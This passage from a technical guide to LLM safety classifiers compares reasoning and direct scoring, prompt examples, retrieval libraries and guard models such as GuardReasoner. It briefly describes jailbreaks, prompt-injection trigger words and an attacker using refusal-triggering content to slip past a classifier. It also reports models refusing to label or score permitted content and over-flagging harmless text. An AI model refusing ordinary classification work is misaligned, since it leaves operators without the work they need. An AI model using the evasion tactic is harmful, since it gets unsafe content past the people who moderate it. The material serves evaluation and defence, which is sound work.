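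| How do I kill a process that won't stop? | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| Which garden plants could poison my dog? | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| What time is it in Lima? | 0.02 | 0.002 |

At a threshold of 0.5, reasoning is clearly better. It catches the request about the grandfather and clears the question about the computer process, so it gets seven of the eight messages right, compared with five for direct answers. If the operator can't accept any false alarms on these messages, direct answers with a threshold just above 0.65 still catch three of the four harmful ones. With reasoning, the nurse scene forces the threshold above 0.996, and the classifier catches none of them.

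Confident mistakes do harm when they rank among or above the correct detections. Extreme scores alone would do no harm because, as Na points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), stretching all the scores towards 0 and 1 leaves the items in the same order.

XSTest has 446 answers, so a 1% false-positive rate allows at most four false positives. A handful of harmless answers with top scores could therefore explain why the fine-tuned model detected no harmful answers at that rate when it reasoned first. The same model detected 78.2% when it answered directly.

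A developer could run the reasoning many times and average the scores, but this would multiply the cost and might not help much. When Na re-ran the reasoning of a trained guard model and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that most confident mistakes would recur on every run.

### Confidence stated in words

If reasoning degrades the token score, a developer could instead ask the model how confident it is. Chegini and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B for a classification and a confidence between 0 and 100, then scored the same answers by token probability and by stated confidence. The table shows average detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

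| Score | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token score | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Stated confidence detected nothing on five of the nine test sets when the model answered directly, and on four when it reasoned first. Yet the two kinds of score ranked the items similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. The researchers attribute the failures to the coarseness of the stated numbers, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that models use very few confidence levels.

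Reasoning improved stated confidence and removed nearly all of the token score's lead over it. On OpenAI's moderation set, detection was 29.0% with stated confidence after reasoning and 6.7% with the token score. A developer whose reasoning model hides its token probabilities may therefore lose less than one would expect from the direct-answer column, although 15.5% is poor either way.

The prompt's wording also made a large difference to the penalty for reasoning, so the size of that penalty is not a fixed property of the model. With token-probability scoring, QwQ-32B detected 8.1% after reasoning under the plain prompt and 16.8% under the prompt that also asked for a confidence number. When it answered directly, its detection rate barely changed, from 31.7% to 30.6%.

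### Asking for certainty, and averaging two scores

Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one adds a sentence telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if its certainty reaches a threshold, such as 90%. With reasoning on, this raised detection on ToxicChat at a 1% false-positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction helped less, or not at all, when the models answered directly, but direct answers still did better overall. The sentence is easy to add, so it is worth trying when a developer has other reasons to keep the reasoning.

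The other remedy is to run the classifier twice, once with reasoning and once without, and average the two scores. This works because the score given after reasoning is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so it determines whether an item's average falls in an upper or a lower band, while the direct score orders the items within each band. In the invented example, the nurse scene averages 0.82 and three of the four harmful messages average between 0.85 and 0.97. A threshold between 0.82 and 0.85 catches those three without a false alarm, as direct answers did, and a threshold of 0.5 still gets seven of the eight messages right, as reasoning did.

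The paper's main evidence for averaging comes from hallucination detection. On CovidQA, a set of questions about medical papers, QwQ-32B detected 26.6% of unsupported answers at a 1% false-positive rate when it answered directly, 70.6% when it reasoned, and 79.2% when the two scores were averaged. Reasoning did well here because it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers at the default threshold. On the safety sets, the same model wrongly flagged 17.3% of harmless items.

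That comparison suggests checking a reasoning classifier's default false-positive rate against the rate the operator can accept. If the two are close, the threshold hardly needs to move and confident mistakes do little damage. If the default rate is many times too high, adjusting the threshold is unlikely to fix it.

The researchers reported safety results for averaging only on the five general-purpose models. Averaging kept detection within about three points of direct answering for all five, and for Qwen2.5 14B it gave better accuracy (81.8% against 79.4%) and slightly better detection (33.9% against 32.6%). The reasoning models had lost far more detection, and averaging might help them less.

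### Guard models trained to reason

Chegini and colleagues trained their Llama model on data from GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before giving its labels. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025, *GuardReasoner*) built that data from about 127,000 labelled examples in four public datasets. They gave GPT-4o each example with its correct labels and had it write the reasoning leading to those labels, which took 3.6 steps on average. They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to produce both the reasoning and the labels.

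A second stage of training focused on borderline cases. The researchers had the trained model answer each example several times and kept the examples it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They then trained it to prefer a right answer and its reasoning over a wrong one, giving more weight to the examples it got wrong most often.

The largest GuardReasoner had an average F1 of 84.1% across three tasks (spotting harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals). Prompting GPT-4o to reason raised its average from 73.7% to 78.6%, but prompting GPT-4 to reason added only 0.3 points. GPT-4o's gain is hard to interpret because it often declined to classify the text, and the researchers counted that as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal".

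The contribution of reasoning to GuardReasoner's success is disputed. In its researchers' own comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% when trained on labels alone and 83.3% when trained on the same examples with reasoning added. But the 67.5% looks suspiciously low, since a model trained on the labels of only one of the four datasets scored 78.9%.

Na ran a cleaner comparison by training two versions of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same examples and schedule. The version that wrote its reasoning before the labels scored 81.35%, and the version that wrote only the labels scored 81.42%. Na also trained ModernBERT, a 395-million-parameter encoder that reads the input once and outputs labels without generating text. It scored 82.9%, compared with 82.05% for the smallest GuardReasoner. At a 1% false-positive rate, the encoder detected 44.8% of harmful items and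 the reasoning guard detected 10.1%.

That last gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the encoder and the reasoning guard also differ in many other ways. But it is very close to the gap Chegini and colleagues found in a single model, where they got 40.0% with reasoning off and 13.8% with it on.

Na argues that the guard's verdict is usually fixed before the guard starts writing, and that the reasoning only justifies that verdict. Besides the re-runs, the evidence comes from a simple classifier fitted to the guard's internal activations at the moment of the verdict. This classifier already gave a probability of harm of 0.67 when applied near the start of the reasoning, about the same as at the end.

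This may well be true of guards that learned from explanations written to fit a known label, but it is not true of every prompted model. Reasoning changed many of the untrained Llama 3 8B's verdicts, mostly by making it more lenient. When Chegini and colleagues switched reasoning on, the model cleared 705 of the 1,095 harmless items it had wrongly flagged and wrongly flagged only 63 new ones. Its overall accuracy still fell, so it must also have cleared many harmful items.

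All these comparisons depend on public labels that contain many errors. Liu and colleagues had three annotators re-examine items on which GuardReasoner disagreed with the original label. With the corrected labels, the largest model's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1% to 89.9%. The annotators evidently found many wrong labels, but the rise overstates the improvement because they saw the model's explanations and checked only the cases where it had been marked wrong. GPT-4o with reasoning gained just 3.3 points from the same corrections.

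Wrong labels lower the measured detection rate most at strict thresholds. Suppose 3% of the items labelled harmless are in fact harmful. A perfect classifier would score those items as high as the other harmful ones. Limiting its apparent false positives to 1% would let it flag only a third of the mislabelled items, so it would also detect only about a third of the correctly labelled harmful ones. The low detection figures in these studies are thus partly due to errors in the test sets. Label errors affect direct answers too, so they don't explain the gap on their own, but they would widen it if the classifier recognised more of the mislabelled harm when it reasoned first.

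Later guard models have tried to keep the benefits of reasoning without writing it out. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, trained a guard that feeds its internal state back into itself a few times instead of producing words. The 8-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 84.9% and took 57 milliseconds per item, compared with 84.0% and 792 milliseconds for GuardReasoner. A separate small model writes an explanation when an auditor wants one. In the same comparison, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, which gives its labels directly, reached 84.5% with the more favourable of two ways of counting its "controversial" label. At least on these benchmarks, a guard model does not need written reasoning to perform well.

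GuardReasoner is also weaker on text unlike its training data. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports that GuardReasoner's largest version had an F1 of 80.6% on the thinking that other reasoning models write, while a much smaller guard trained on such text had 87.5%.

### Long policies and newer models

Na suggests that the standard benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, and expects reasoning to help more when a policy has several steps or rules that interact. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) found evidence for this with Qwen3-4B, a small model whose thinking can be turned on and off. When given a list of rules, the model had an F1 of 26.9% without thinking and 55.1% with it.

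Li and colleagues then deleted only the rules that an item broke, so that the right verdict became "safe". The model changed its verdict to "safe" in 82% of cases with thinking and 64% without. Thinking also made it less sensitive to the order of the rules. When the researchers shuffled the list, its verdicts agreed 89.1% of the time with thinking and 79.6% without. These results cover only plain verdicts at the default setting, so thinking could help the model follow the rules and still leave its score useless at a 1% false-positive rate.

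Training can supply some of the same benefit. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) trained a guard model on 40,000 synthetic policies and conventional safety data, and included reasoning in a third of the examples so that the model could answer with or without it. On test policies with a median of ten rules, the model's direct answers came within 1.3 F1 points of its reasoned ones. But when Li and colleagues gave it their deletion test, it changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases. It may have learned to recognize typical violations better than it learned to check the policy's rules.

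A classifier can also reason only about difficult items. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model from Ant Group for text and images. In its hybrid mode, the model first quickly answers "safe" or "unsafe" and writes out its reasoning only if it is not confident. The developers argue that long reasoning adds little on routine messages and helps most when an operator has changed the policy or the harm is only implied. They also found that a quick first verdict can bias the reasoning that follows toward the same answer, and they adjusted the training to weaken that effect.

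The best evidence for stronger general-purpose models comes from *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026), a paper from Singapore's government technology agency. The researchers collected 770 harmless prompts from public-service chatbots, many chosen because they resemble attacks, and generated 159 jailbreaks and similar attacks. Their prompt makes the classifier record the user's intent, the level of harm and any signs of a legitimate safety purpose, then criticise its own draft verdict before giving the final one.

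Prompting the model to write out its reasoning steps before the verdict beat a prompt from OpenAI's Guardrails library that asks for the verdict directly, with every model tested. The two prompts also define attacks differently, so the written steps may not explain all of the improvement. Turning on the models' built-in thinking as well did not raise F1 for any of them, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. This suggests that using both kinds of reasoning is wasteful, but it doesn't support answering directly, because the models were already reasoning in their written answers.

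GPT-5.1, with the written steps and without built-in thinking, caught 78.6% of the attacks with a precision of 97.7%. It caught 125 attacks and raised 3 false alarms among the 770 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 0.4% at the default threshold. A strong model with precise instructions can therefore reason in writing and still raise few false alarms. Gemini 3 Flash caught more attacks, 91.8%, but raised about 37 false alarms, a rate of 4.8%. To lower that rate to 1%, an operator could choose a threshold only from the six score levels that the researchers built from the model's verdict and its stated confidence of high, medium or low.

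## Adding labelled examples to the prompt

The invented hacking policy forbids fiction containing anything that would work if copied out, but it doesn't define how much detail makes a fictional break-in work. Two short scenes, one labelled "allow" and one labelled "flag", would show roughly where the limit is. Examples can also convey tone. Bluesky's definition of a "rude" post includes disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose", and a dozen past decisions would probably explain that phrase better than another paragraph of definitions.

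Majumdar and colleagues compare rules to civil law, which relies on written codes, and examples to common law, which relies on earlier rulings. Like a ruling without an opinion, a label without an explanation leaves the model to guess the reason for it. If someone swears at a stranger in a flagged post, the model has to work out whether the flag depends on the swearing or on the target being a stranger, which a rule can specify in one sentence.

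A developer who adds examples has to choose how many to use, which ones, in what balance and in what order. These choices matter because a model learns more from examples than which label goes with which text. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that examples also convey the permitted answers, the kind of input to expect and the prompt's format. Reordering the same examples can substantially change a model's predictions.

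### Anthropic's many-shot prompts

Sharma and colleagues tested how much a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet would gain from more examples. They first ran the zero-shot classifier on their synthetic training data and kept the items it got wrong. They then randomly selected items shorter than 1,000 tokens (words and word fragments) from these errors. They put equal numbers of harmful and harmless items in the prompt, in alternating order.

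At fixed false-positive limits, adding more examples generally improved detection. But each added example makes the prompt longer for every message the classifier checks. With 32 examples close to the length limit, the model would have to process almost 32,000 tokens before a message that might have only 20. The researchers concluded that they could not keep adding examples. The method is also hard to use on an answer that is still being written. Even with 32 examples, it did worse than a smaller trained classifier.

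Items the classifier gets wrong are sensible examples to add to the prompt, since those it already gets right are probably less useful. But some apparent mistakes may be items with wrong labels. Suppose 3% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and the zero-shot classifier gives the correct answer 90% of the time, regardless of whether the label is right. It will disagree with the label on 9.7% of items because it made a mistake and on 2.7% because the label is wrong. About 22% of the apparent mistakes are therefore label errors, so someone should read the examples before they go into the prompt.

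The length limit also keeps the examples from showing a harmful request buried in pages of harmless text, one of the tricks Anthropic warns about in its prompt.

Many-shot prompting of a classifier differs from many-shot jailbreaking. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes many-shot jailbreaking as an attack that fills a prompt with enough harmful demonstrations to override a model's safety training.

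### Examples instead of a detailed policy

Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether examples could replace most of Bluesky's policy. They used ten past posts for each of nine harm labels, plus ten safe posts. The prompts contained the one-sentence label definitions but not the rest of the policy, because the many images in the examples took up too much room.

The researchers chose the harmful examples in three ways. Random examples could be any posts that Bluesky had given the label. For the other two, they used a model that converts each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar posts get similar numbers. Prototypical examples were the ten posts closest to the average for their label. Contextual examples were the ten posts closest to the one under review, so they changed with every post.

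Prototypical examples worked best. The table compares them with the full written policy on the benchmark's random posts.

| Model | Precision, policy | Precision, examples | Recall, policy | Recall, examples | F1, policy | F1, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

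The random posts include fewer than 30 harmful ones, so these F1 differences mean very little. Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 had similar F1 scores with examples and with the policy, even though the examples helped both models catch most of the harmful posts they had missed with the policy. Gemma 4 also raised about twice as many false alarms with examples. This trade-off could suit a service where people review every flag, but not one that blocks posts automatically. Most of the other open-weight models, including Qwen3.5, did worse with examples than with the policy.

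Using examples was also much slower and more expensive. Gemma 4 processed about 10 posts a minute with examples, 6.5 times slower than with the full policy. Labelling all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost $113 with prototypical examples and $41 with the policy. With GPT-5.6, it cost $2,001 with the examples and $63 with the policy. Much of the extra cost came from processing the images in the examples, so examples should add less to the cost of a text-only classifier.

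The experiment used examples in place of the detailed policy, so it doesn't show whether adding a few examples to a prompt that already contains a detailed policy would improve it. Inan and colleagues got a small gain by adding examples to Llama Guard's prompt, which suggests it might, but Llama Guard is a trained classifier, so the result may not apply to a model that is only prompted.

### Why the most similar examples did worst

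Contextual examples, the past decisions most like the current post, performed worst in this experiment, although one would expect them to help most. Across ten models, the average false-positive rate on random posts was 13.6% with prototypical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with contextual ones. Llama 4 flagged 2% of posts from verified organisations with the written policy and 30.9% with contextual examples. Gemini was the exception, with 4 to 23 false positives on the 1,000 random posts, depending on the method.

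False alarms for rudeness rose from 523 with prototypical examples to 1,247 with contextual ones, totalled over all the models. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the models were matching superficial words and images instead of judging the content.

The design of the prompts probably encouraged this. For each post, the researchers retrieved ten similar examples of every harm label, so the prompt for even a harmless joke included dozens of harmful posts that resembled it. The safe examples came from the verified organisations, whose posts are presumably more formal than most. A casual post could therefore look more like the harmful examples than the safe ones just because of its tone.

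The open-weight models also couldn't fit all the examples into one prompt, so the researchers divided the labels into three groups, ran the model once for each group and flagged a post if any run flagged it. If each run wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts, independently of the others, the three together would wrongly flag about 14%. Splitting the labels affected all three ways of choosing examples, so it doesn't explain why contextual examples did worst, but it makes the comparison with the written policy less fair.

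Even prototypical examples did not convey some of the policy's exceptions. Gemma 4 called 27 of the posts that Bluesky had moderated safe when given the policy but unsafe when given the examples. Human annotators judged 22 of them safe. Several contained mild profanity or insults, such as "You're going to hell". Ten safe posts from respectable organisations are unlikely to show a model when the policy allows crude language. Harmless examples need to include posts that look harmful, like the hard negatives that Inan and colleagues chose for their prompts.

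Explicit examples can also trigger the provider's own filters. Google's API blocked Gemini from judging 11.4% of the moderated posts when the prompt contained examples, compared with at most 0.7% when it contained only the policy.

### Looking up examples in a library

Despite these results, retrieving examples has a big practical advantage. A developer can keep thousands of them in a library, show the model only a few at a time, and add new ones without retraining. The general technique of looking up relevant material and adding it to a prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

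*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Meta for checking requests to image generators. Its library held about 7,000 examples, half safe and half unsafe, each with a short explanation. For every request, the system retrieved the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones and gave them to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers had already trained this model to classify requests with such examples in its prompt, so the system is a trained classifier with a few-shot prompt.

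The original library performed poorly on a new dataset, I2P++, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.229. Adding 1,691 examples from the held-out parts of I2P++ and another dataset raised the area to 0.791 without retraining the model.

The gain is impressive, but it may have been unusually easy to achieve on I2P++, where the unsafe items are prompts for image generators and the safe items are captions from a collection of ordinary photographs. The new examples could have helped the model use surface features to recognise which collection a text came from, and therefore its label. That would improve the score but would not help with real users, whose safe and unsafe requests come from the same place.

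A small number of new examples gave most of the benefit. The score on I2P++, measured on a set that also included misspelled and otherwise disguised versions of the requests, rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with 212 new examples and to 0.677 with all 1,691. Showing the model more examples at a time had rapidly diminishing returns. The score was 0.303 with no examples in the prompt, 0.632 with two, 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight.

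Chen and colleagues then tested whether the model would follow examples that contradicted what it had learned. They reversed every label in the original library and removed the explanations. The model switched to "unsafe" on 99.5% of the safe requests, but to "safe" on only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. Alloula and colleagues similarly had trouble getting models to approve content the models had learned to treat as harmful. New examples may therefore be a quick way to make a classifier catch a new kind of harm, but they may not work well for reducing false alarms.

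Google has used the same technique on advertisements. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives a language model retrieved examples and extra reasoning information. The system can start enforcing against a new pattern of violations within days. Chen and colleagues estimate that updating Class-RAG's library takes minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks.

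A library can help only if it contains something relevant. *CARO* (2026) criticises Class-RAG for drawing analogies only to cases already in its database, which is a problem when an attack is unlike any of them. *RAG-Safe* (2026) reports that conventional retrieval systems, both commercial and open-source, consistently missed unsafe content in a small test. For that test, the researchers kept all paraphrases of an item together, in either the library or the test set, so that a system could not score well just by finding a labelled rewording of the test item.

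### Precedents after a change of policy

Old examples can also become wrong when the policy changes. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this at Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network RedNote. Professional moderators sorted 50,000 RedNote posts related to hostility between men and women into four levels of risk. The researchers then revised the policy to exempt things like sadness over a breakup and purely legal information, which changed the correct label of 10,000 posts.

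Their own method, CaseLaw, finds the 16 past cases most similar to a new post and takes a vote among their labels, instead of asking a language model for a verdict. A case's label counts only if the case is similar enough to the post. The minimum similarity varies from case to case and is higher for cases where the harm is only implied. If no case meets its minimum, a person reviews the post. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases.

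The table shows recall averaged over the four risk levels, so random guessing would score 25%. The zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned classifiers all use Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The few-shot classifier retrieves its examples from a library that keeps the old labels after the policy changes.

| Method | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.8% | 46.1% |
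| Few-shot, retrieved examples | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama Guard | 58.8% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |

Under the original policy, retrieved examples added about 15 percentage points to zero-shot prompting. After the policy changed, the outdated examples still added about 8, so on average they were better than none. There may still be serious errors on the posts whose labels changed, since the old examples would suggest the wrong label for them.

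CaseLaw's advantage after the change is less impressive given the new labels it required. If the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in its library needed relabelling. The few-shot classifier got no new labels, and the fine-tuned model's drop suggests that the researchers did not retrain it on them either. A fairer test would give every method the same corrected labels and also compare how long each update took. Class-RAG's performance also fell sharply even though its library can be edited, perhaps because its trained model still applied the old standard.

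CaseLaw's success also depends on how it measures similarity. Lu and colleagues trained a separate model on 100,000 annotated posts to extract a post's main claim, topic, type of expression and most suspicious sentences, and CaseLaw compares these extracts. On a subset of 2,000 posts, it recognised 88.0% of the safe posts and 85.2% of the unsafe ones. When it compared the original posts instead, those figures fell to 68.8% and 64.6%.

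This may help explain why retrieval worked here and failed on Bluesky. An embedding of a whole post can put an insult next to a joke about the same politician, and the extracts are meant to separate them. CaseLaw also retrieves the nearest cases regardless of their labels. If 14 of the 16 nearest cases are safe, that is good evidence the new post is safe too. The Bluesky prompts always contained the same number of examples for each label, so their proportions gave no such evidence.

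### Skewed libraries and misleading examples

A company that fills its library from moderation logs will probably collect far more cases with some labels than others. Lu and colleagues varied the balance of labels in CaseLaw's library while keeping its size at 40,000 cases. With equal numbers of each label, the average F1 was 83.8%. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the average F1 fell to 69.3%, and the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%.

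Near-duplicates did similar damage. F1 fell to 69.5% when three quarters of the cases belonged to groups of near-identical posts, because a group of copies can outvote the other cases. A language model might weigh the examples more sensibly than a vote does, so these figures don't apply directly to few-shot prompts, though copies would still waste space in the prompt.

Labelled examples can reduce accuracy even when they are balanced and every label is correct. Qiu and colleagues showed this outside safety, by prompting models to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They gave the models 32 labelled sentences and replaced between a quarter and all of them with edited versions. For example, "I can say" this film is wonderful became "I can't say" it is, and the label changed from positive to negative to match. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell across several families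 of models, sometimes below the zero-shot result, and the drop was generally larger for smaller models.

The researchers think this happens because a model uses examples to infer what kind of text to expect as well as what the task is. After many examples in which a negation reverses the meaning, it may start to reverse the meaning of ordinary sentences too. Qiu and colleagues found similar drops on logic and maths problems when the examples contained irrelevant facts or numbers.

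The same thing could plausibly happen with a safety prompt whose harmful examples are all elaborate role-play jailbreaks. The model might flag harmless fiction or miss a plainly worded harmful request. Anthropic's method of collecting mistakes could produce such a prompt if most of the zero-shot classifier's mistakes were of one kind.

Reading an example is therefore not enough to know whether it helps. Qiu and colleagues define the usefulness of an example by what happens when it is removed. If $R(D)$ is the error rate with the full set of examples $D$, the usefulness of example $i$ is

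$$u_i = R(D \setminus i) - R(D)$$

where $D \setminus i$ is the same set without that example. A negative value means that the classifier does better without it. Measuring this for 32 examples takes 33 runs over a labelled test set. The test set has to be large, because removing one example may change only a few verdicts, and the developer needs a separate one for the final evaluation. For a safety classifier, it would be better to replace the error rate with the share of harmful items missed at the false-positive rate the service can accept. Otherwise an example could look useful just because it makes the classifier stricter.

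## Refusals, over-flagging and models judging their own text

Clear rules and well-chosen examples can't fix every error, because a general-purpose model has already learned from its safety training what to refuse and what to treat as harmful. Four of the resulting failures are easy to confuse, but they look different in the logs and need different fixes.

| Failure | What the logs show | What to try first |
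|---|---|---|
| The classifier gives no verdict | A refusal, an empty reply or an answer to the user's request where the label should be | Write the opening words of the reply, and send unlabelled items to a backup model |
| The classifier applies its own idea of harm | Valid verdicts that stay the same when the policy changes | Test on items where the policy departs from the usual norms |
| The classifier reacts to alarming words | Flags on harmless items that disappear after rewording | Add exceptions and harmless lookalikes to the prompt |
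| The guarded model answers a request that it would itself label harmful | A "harmful" verdict next to a full answer | Have software block the request |

### When no verdict comes back

Some models refuse to label hateful posts, even though the label is only a word or two. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) compares nine models on about 1,180 social media posts that combine an image with text. GPT-5 refused to label 22% of them. The other eight models each refused less than 1%, and GPT-5-mini refused none, so a developer can't assume that models from the same company will behave alike.

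When a model refuses to classify a post, someone has to decide how to count it. Of the 261 posts that GPT-5 refused, 152 were hateful and 109 were not, including some that quoted hateful material to condemn it. Counting refusals as flags would add 109 false alarms, while counting them as safe would let 152 hateful posts through. The researchers left refused posts out of their accuracy figures, which is common in research, but a live service has to do something with every post.

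Researchers reduced GPT-5's refusals to 6.5% by using a mock trial, in which one prompted agent lists possible signs of hate, another rebuts them, and a third gives the verdict. They think this works because the model treats the task as weighing evidence instead of producing hate speech. However, the trial takes several calls per post, and the model can refuse at any of them. Models that had refused nothing before, such as GPT-4o, refused about 0.5% of the posts.

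Models refuse more often when they must write a version of the offensive text. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to rewrite hateful text in a harmless form refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. A developer whose classifier often refuses could therefore try asking for the label alone, without a summary or quotation.

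Images can make refusals harder to predict. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, found that the model refused to classify 144 of 487 memes. When they sent the images from those memes without the text, it refused 72 of the 144 again, including a popular, harmless picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. They attributed the other 72 refusals to the text, though the combination of text and image could also have been the cause. Their accuracy table is unreliable because they describe it as excluding refusals, but its counts add up to all 487 memes.

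They also point out that an attacker could add material known to trigger a refusal, which would get the message through if the service treats a missing verdict as safe. As with unintelligible text, the right default depends on how harmful a miss would be. A service can also send these items to a second model or a human moderator.

Refusals can also disappear from the records. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used Claude to score models' answers to six safety prompts in Portuguese. Claude refused to score any answer to two of the prompts, whatever the answer contained. Anthropic's software returns a refusal as a normal response with "refusal" as the stop reason, so it doesn't cause an error. The averages therefore covered only four of the six prompts without any warning, and the researchers found the same problem in all eight of the project's earlier score files.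 They now report the number of items scored and the number of refusals next to each average.

In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to judge 34 (4.25%) of 800 prompt-answer pairs. The researchers labelled those 34 by hand and included them in the results.

Without an explicit stop reason, a developer has to recognise refusals from their wording, which is less reliable. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) describes a program that searches chatbot answers for phrases such as "I can't help". The program agreed with human readers on 80% of 200 answers and counted more refusals than they did. Refusals are easier to detect when a classifier has only two permitted replies, because the developer can treat any other reply as a missing verdict.

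A model can fail to give a verdict without refusing. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) left the Llama models out of their results in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* because every version they tried failed more than half the time to answer a yes-or-no question about harm. Such a model may be rambling or answering the user's request instead of labelling it. The format of Anthropic's wrapper guards against both, but no format helps if the provider's own filter blocks the call, as Google's did when Majumdar and colleagues put explicit examples in their prompts.

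### When the model applies its own standard

A classifier that ignores its policy is harder to notice because it still returns verdicts on time and in the right format. The models that Alloula and colleagues tested often ignored the policy when its definition of harm differed from what they had learned in training.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares six general-purpose models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that were given the same instructions for judging requests and answers. The models often disagreed, and how much they disagreed varied with the criterion and the kind of harm. This suggests that verdicts depend on the model as well as the instructions, though some of the disagreement may reflect differences in ability.

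The models' own standards are easiest to see when the prompt contains no policy. Mariaccia and colleagues told six general-purpose models only to label each prompt benign or harmful. All six flagged every harmful prompt about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none flagged more than 30% of the "expert advice" prompts that the researchers considered harmful. A company that wants its chatbot to avoid giving professional advice would have to state this in the classifier's prompt and then check that the classifier complies.

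Anthropic has tested whether earlier safety training gets in the way even after a model has been retrained as a classifier. Sharma and colleagues trained chemical-weapons classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the same data and settings each time:

- a base model, which had only learned to predict text
- a version trained to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a version with additional training to be helpful even when that meant being harmful

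The base model produced the best classifiers for inputs and outputs. The researchers suggest that earlier training creates tendencies that conflict with the new task's definition of harm. For example, a model trained to be harmless may treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, while the researchers' policy covers only explosives relevant to chemical weapons.

They think the helpful-only version did worse than the base model for similar reasons. That is plausible, since a habit of leniency could conflict with the policy just as a habit of caution could. But they didn't test this explanation, and it's also possible that any chatbot training makes a model harder to turn into a classifier.

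Prompted classifiers probably have this problem too. Developers can't easily avoid it by prompting a base model, because base models are poor at following instructions, so they normally prompt a model that has already had safety training. If fitting that model's weights to labelled examples doesn't fully remove the effects of its safety training, a few paragraphs of policy in a prompt probably won't either. The experiment compared only trained classifiers, though, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a prompted one loses.

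A developer can test whether the classifier follows the policy by running the same items with the policy, without it, and with one rule reversed. If reversing a rule doesn't change the verdicts on the items it covers, the classifier isn't applying that rule. Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral class names helped in Alloula and colleagues' tests. If that doesn't help enough, the remaining options are a different model or a trained classifier.

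### Alarming words in harmless text

A classifier can also misread text and flag it, even though the text is harmless by both the policy's standard and the classifier's own. For example, it might flag "How do I kill a process that won't stop?", which is a question about computers. If it allows the same question with "end" in place of "kill", the word "kill" caused the flag. The subject is the more likely cause when the classifier flags a frank question about drug doses however politely the user words it.

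Two common tests for over-flagging are XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain words like "kill", and OR-Bench, which contains prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. Trained guard models can do quite well on both. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, Arbiter, flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (2.2%) and 11 of 805 ordinary instructions (1.4%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

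Other guard models are more sensitive to certain words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) uses NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection attacks, which slip instructions into the text a model reads. IBM's Granite guard flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one such word and 12 of 113 with three, while ShieldGemma flagged none. A low rate can also mean that a classifier rarely flags anything. Two other detectors in *HE-Guardrail* flagged almost no harmless prompts, which the paper attributes partly to more permissive rules.

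These figures are for trained classifiers, and comparable results for prompted general-purpose models are hard to find. The available evidence comes from other datasets and suggests that rates vary widely between models. With Mariaccia and colleagues' one-line prompt, DeepSeek V3 flagged 0.7% of 330 ordinary harmless requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 11.5%. Both models are old, but they were given the same prompt, so the difference came from the models.

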